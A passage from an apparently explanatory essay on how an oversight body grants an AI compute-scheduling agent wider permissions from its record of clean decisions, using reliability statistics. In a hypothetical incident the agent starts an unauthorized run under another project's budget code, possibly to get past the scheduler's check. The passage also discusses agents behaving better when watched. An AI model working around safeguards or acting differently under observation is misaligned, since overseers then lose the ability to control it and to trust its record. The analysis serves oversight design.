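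The body could allow more if it had other reasons to trust the system. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further use a clean record supports, given the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault. To be 90 percent confident of a further clean stretch as long as the record, the body would need to have started with a probability of 67 percent. For a stretch a third as long, it would need about 41 percent. They find such confidence plausible for simple safety monitors, but not generally for complex control functions that rely on machine learning. The body might therefore have it in the scheduler's limits, but is unlikely to have it in the agent.

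The permission should specify a number of decisions rather than a number of days. In one example by Bishop and colleagues, five pilot vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and the company has enough prior confidence to justify five times as much further use. That further use would last ten years with the same five vehicles, but about ten months if the company adds ten vehicles a month. Likewise, if the developer connects the agent to a second cluster, 1,000 decisions will last five days instead of ten.

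The rule also doesn't account for how much each error costs. Between the small and the full envelope, the largest loss from one error grows about 220-fold, while the bound on the error rate falls only tenfold, so the possible average loss per decision rises from about $2.30 to $50. The agent must therefore also propose large jobs before the full-envelope gate, with people deciding whether to start them.

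### Why checked decisions are faster, and when they mislead

If a person checks each proposal before it takes effect, a severe error does harm only if the person misses it. The limit of *n*/3 then doesn't apply, and the agent can add as many decisions to its record as people can check. It can also advise engineers on other clusters, and engineers can deliberately give it difficult cases, such as a project whose budget ran out an hour ago.

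The limit is people's time, since reviewing 27,000 proposals at two minutes each takes 900 hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Checked decisions are misleading evidence if reviewers approve them without reading them. The developer can measure how often this happens by secretly planting unauthorized runs among the proposals. Checked decisions also mislead if the agent behaves better because it knows somebody will look. Even with careful reviewers and an honest agent, only unchecked decisions show how the agent handles the consequences of its own mistakes, because when an engineer rejects a bad allocation, the agent never has to deal with the shortage it would have caused.

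The body therefore lets checked proposals count for the first 3,000 decisions and up to half of the rest. If the agent makes one checked decision on another cluster for every unchecked one, its record grows by two thirds per step. It then needs five steps instead of eight and takes about 135 days instead of 270.

### An unauthorized run in the small envelope

On the second day in the small envelope, in its 200th unchecked decision, the agent starts a run for a chemistry project that has used up its budget. It enters the code of a speech project that still has budget left. The scheduler accepts the job because it checks only that the code is valid and has enough budget. Nine hours later, a speech researcher notices an unfamiliar run and reports it.

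The step back doesn't wait for an explanation:

1. Staff stop the run and return the agent to advice only on every cluster. The developer needs no permission for this.
2. They isolate any model or files that the run produced, replace the passwords it could use, and look for other jobs the agent has scheduled.
3. The developer informs the body within 24 hours and hands the unedited logs to the assigned evaluator.
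4. The agent stays on advice only until the body has decided on the evaluator's report.

The evaluator has to find out why the agent used the wrong code. The agent may have read an outdated plan, or the evaluator may find from the logs that it recognized the budget was empty and chose another code to get past the check. In the first case, the developer can correct the plan and make the scheduler compare each run with its project's purpose. In the second, the agent worked around a safeguard and may have hidden other errors the same way, so a count of clean decisions can't restore trust, and the case goes back to the design gate.

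The evaluator also searches all 3,200 earlier decisions for runs under the wrong code. If reviewers approved two such runs during the advice stage, the record was never clean, and the agent should not have passed the gate. The evaluator asks whether anyone saw signs of the problem earlier and whom they told, because at OpenAI the warnings from May had not reached the leaders who dealt with the July incident.

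Suppose the agent had read an outdated plan. The developer repairs the fault and repeats the design tests, and the agent then builds a new record with people checking every proposal. There are at least three ways to decide how long that record must be:

| Rule | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Ignore the old record and repeat the original requirement | 3,000 |
| Count everything, including the error, until the upper bound is back at 1 in 1,000 | About 1,540 |
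| Count everything, including the error, until the chance that the next 1,000 are clean is back at 75 percent | About 3,260 |

Littlewood and Wright studied this question because of software that shuts down a reactor. A proposed rule required the repaired software to pass the original test again. The rule looked strict because it gave no credit for earlier successes, but they point out that it also ignores the failure as evidence against the software. They prefer a rule like the last one in the table because it concerns whether the system will work in the coming period, which is what people want to know. The body uses the rule they prefer, so the agent needs about 33 days. The new record must consist of new cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the same practice for reactor protection systems, where engineers respond to a failure by taking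 the system offline, fixing it and resuming testing with a new sequence of demands.

None of these rules accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the agent worse, and Littlewood and Wright acknowledge this about their own calculation. The method of Bishop and colleagues is much stricter, because a single mishap removes all confidence in future operation. They think this is reasonable for early use of a system that should have almost no accidents. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) develops a method in which confidence can grow again after some failures.

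When the agent returns to the small envelope, it gets the same 1,000 unchecked decisions as before. After that, the error still counts and raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so each stretch can be only *n*/4.7 decisions long and the agent needs about 47,000 decisions in total to reach the full envelope. It already has about 6,460, so it needs about 41,000 more, while a new model with no record would need only 30,000. The developer therefore has a reason to replace the model just to get rid of the error.

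### The developer replaces the model

The developer asks to install a newer model. An assessor may limit its conclusions to certain models. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined an Anthropic risk report, covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not Claude Mythos Preview.

New weights need approval, so the new model starts on advice only, after repeating the tests from the design stage. The developer can keep some of the other evidence:

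| Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Scheduler's limits | Kept, if the new model can't get past them in a fresh test |
| List of hazards | Kept, with additions for the new model's abilities |
| Procedure for stopping jobs and informing the body | Kept |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Measured again, because the new model may justify bad proposals more convincingly |
| Tests with wrong or outdated project codes | Repeated with new cases |
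| Record of clean decisions | Started again, with at least 3,000 checked proposals |

Even if the new model is probably better, the old model's record may replace only a small part of the new record. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, reject both discarding an old record and reusing all of it. In their example, a self-driving car with a clean winter record starts driving in summer, and an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and beyond a certain point more winter driving adds almost nothing.

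That car's software stayed the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that taking the old software's reliability as the starting point makes predictions about the new software too optimistic, even if the new software is certain to be more reliable. The body therefore gives the new model no credit for the old model's clean decisions. The developer loses about a month, but the old model can keep working under its own permission in the meantime.

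Whether the old error counts against the new model depends on its cause. If the inquiry traced it to the developer's plan or scheduler, which the new model will also use, it still counts, because changing the model doesn't remove a fault in the developer's own procedures. The new model then needs about 4,740 clean proposals instead of 3,000 to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. If the error came from the old model's weights, the body can drop it from the count.

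### Where the body had to use judgment

The body accepted one expected severe error partly because a small run costs at most $2,300. But 64 chips running for 12 hours can, for example, retrain an existing model to remove its safeguards. The body had no calculation of how likely the agent was to start such a run or what would happen to the resulting model. It decided it could accept the risk only if the scheduler also prevented the agent from copying a finished model out of the cluster.

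The body also had to decide how many of the 3,000 proposals to count as separate cases. Most concerned the same ten projects, so many were not independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can lead to far too much confidence. In some of its examples, a cautious assessor's confidence even begins to fall after a very long clean record, because nearly identical tests would also produce such a record. The body counted all 3,000 only after the engineers had added new projects and unusual budgets.

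For large jobs, the developer could offer 400 checked proposals, all clean. By themselves, these rule out only severe error rates above about 1 in 130. The body had to judge whether starting a large job was similar enough to starting a small one for the other 30,000 decisions to count. It decided that the two were similar enough for reading the plan and checking the budget, but it asked people to keep approving any job above 500 chips for another three months.

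The inquiry's finding that the agent had read an outdated plan was also a judgment. The logs supported it, but an agent trying to hide a workaround might have written the same logs. The evaluator recreated the situation 50 times with the correct plan, and the agent never used another project's code. This made an honest mistake more likely but didn't prove it, because the agent might have recognized the test.

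Finally, the body could have been wrong about the agent altogether. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that a risk estimate should include the chance that the assessment behind it is wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example with new aircraft. If 90 percent of certified types have at most one accident in ten million flights, but 10 percent have one in a hundred, a passenger on a new type has about a one in a thousand chance of an accident per flight, almost all of it due to the 10 percent.

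The agent's 3,000 clean proposals practically rule out a steady severe error rate of one in a hundred, but not the possibility that it proposes only authorized runs while people are checking and behaves differently afterward. The body's members disagreed about how likely that was, and more checked proposals would not have settled the disagreement. They released the small envelope by majority vote and published the minority's reasons with the decision.
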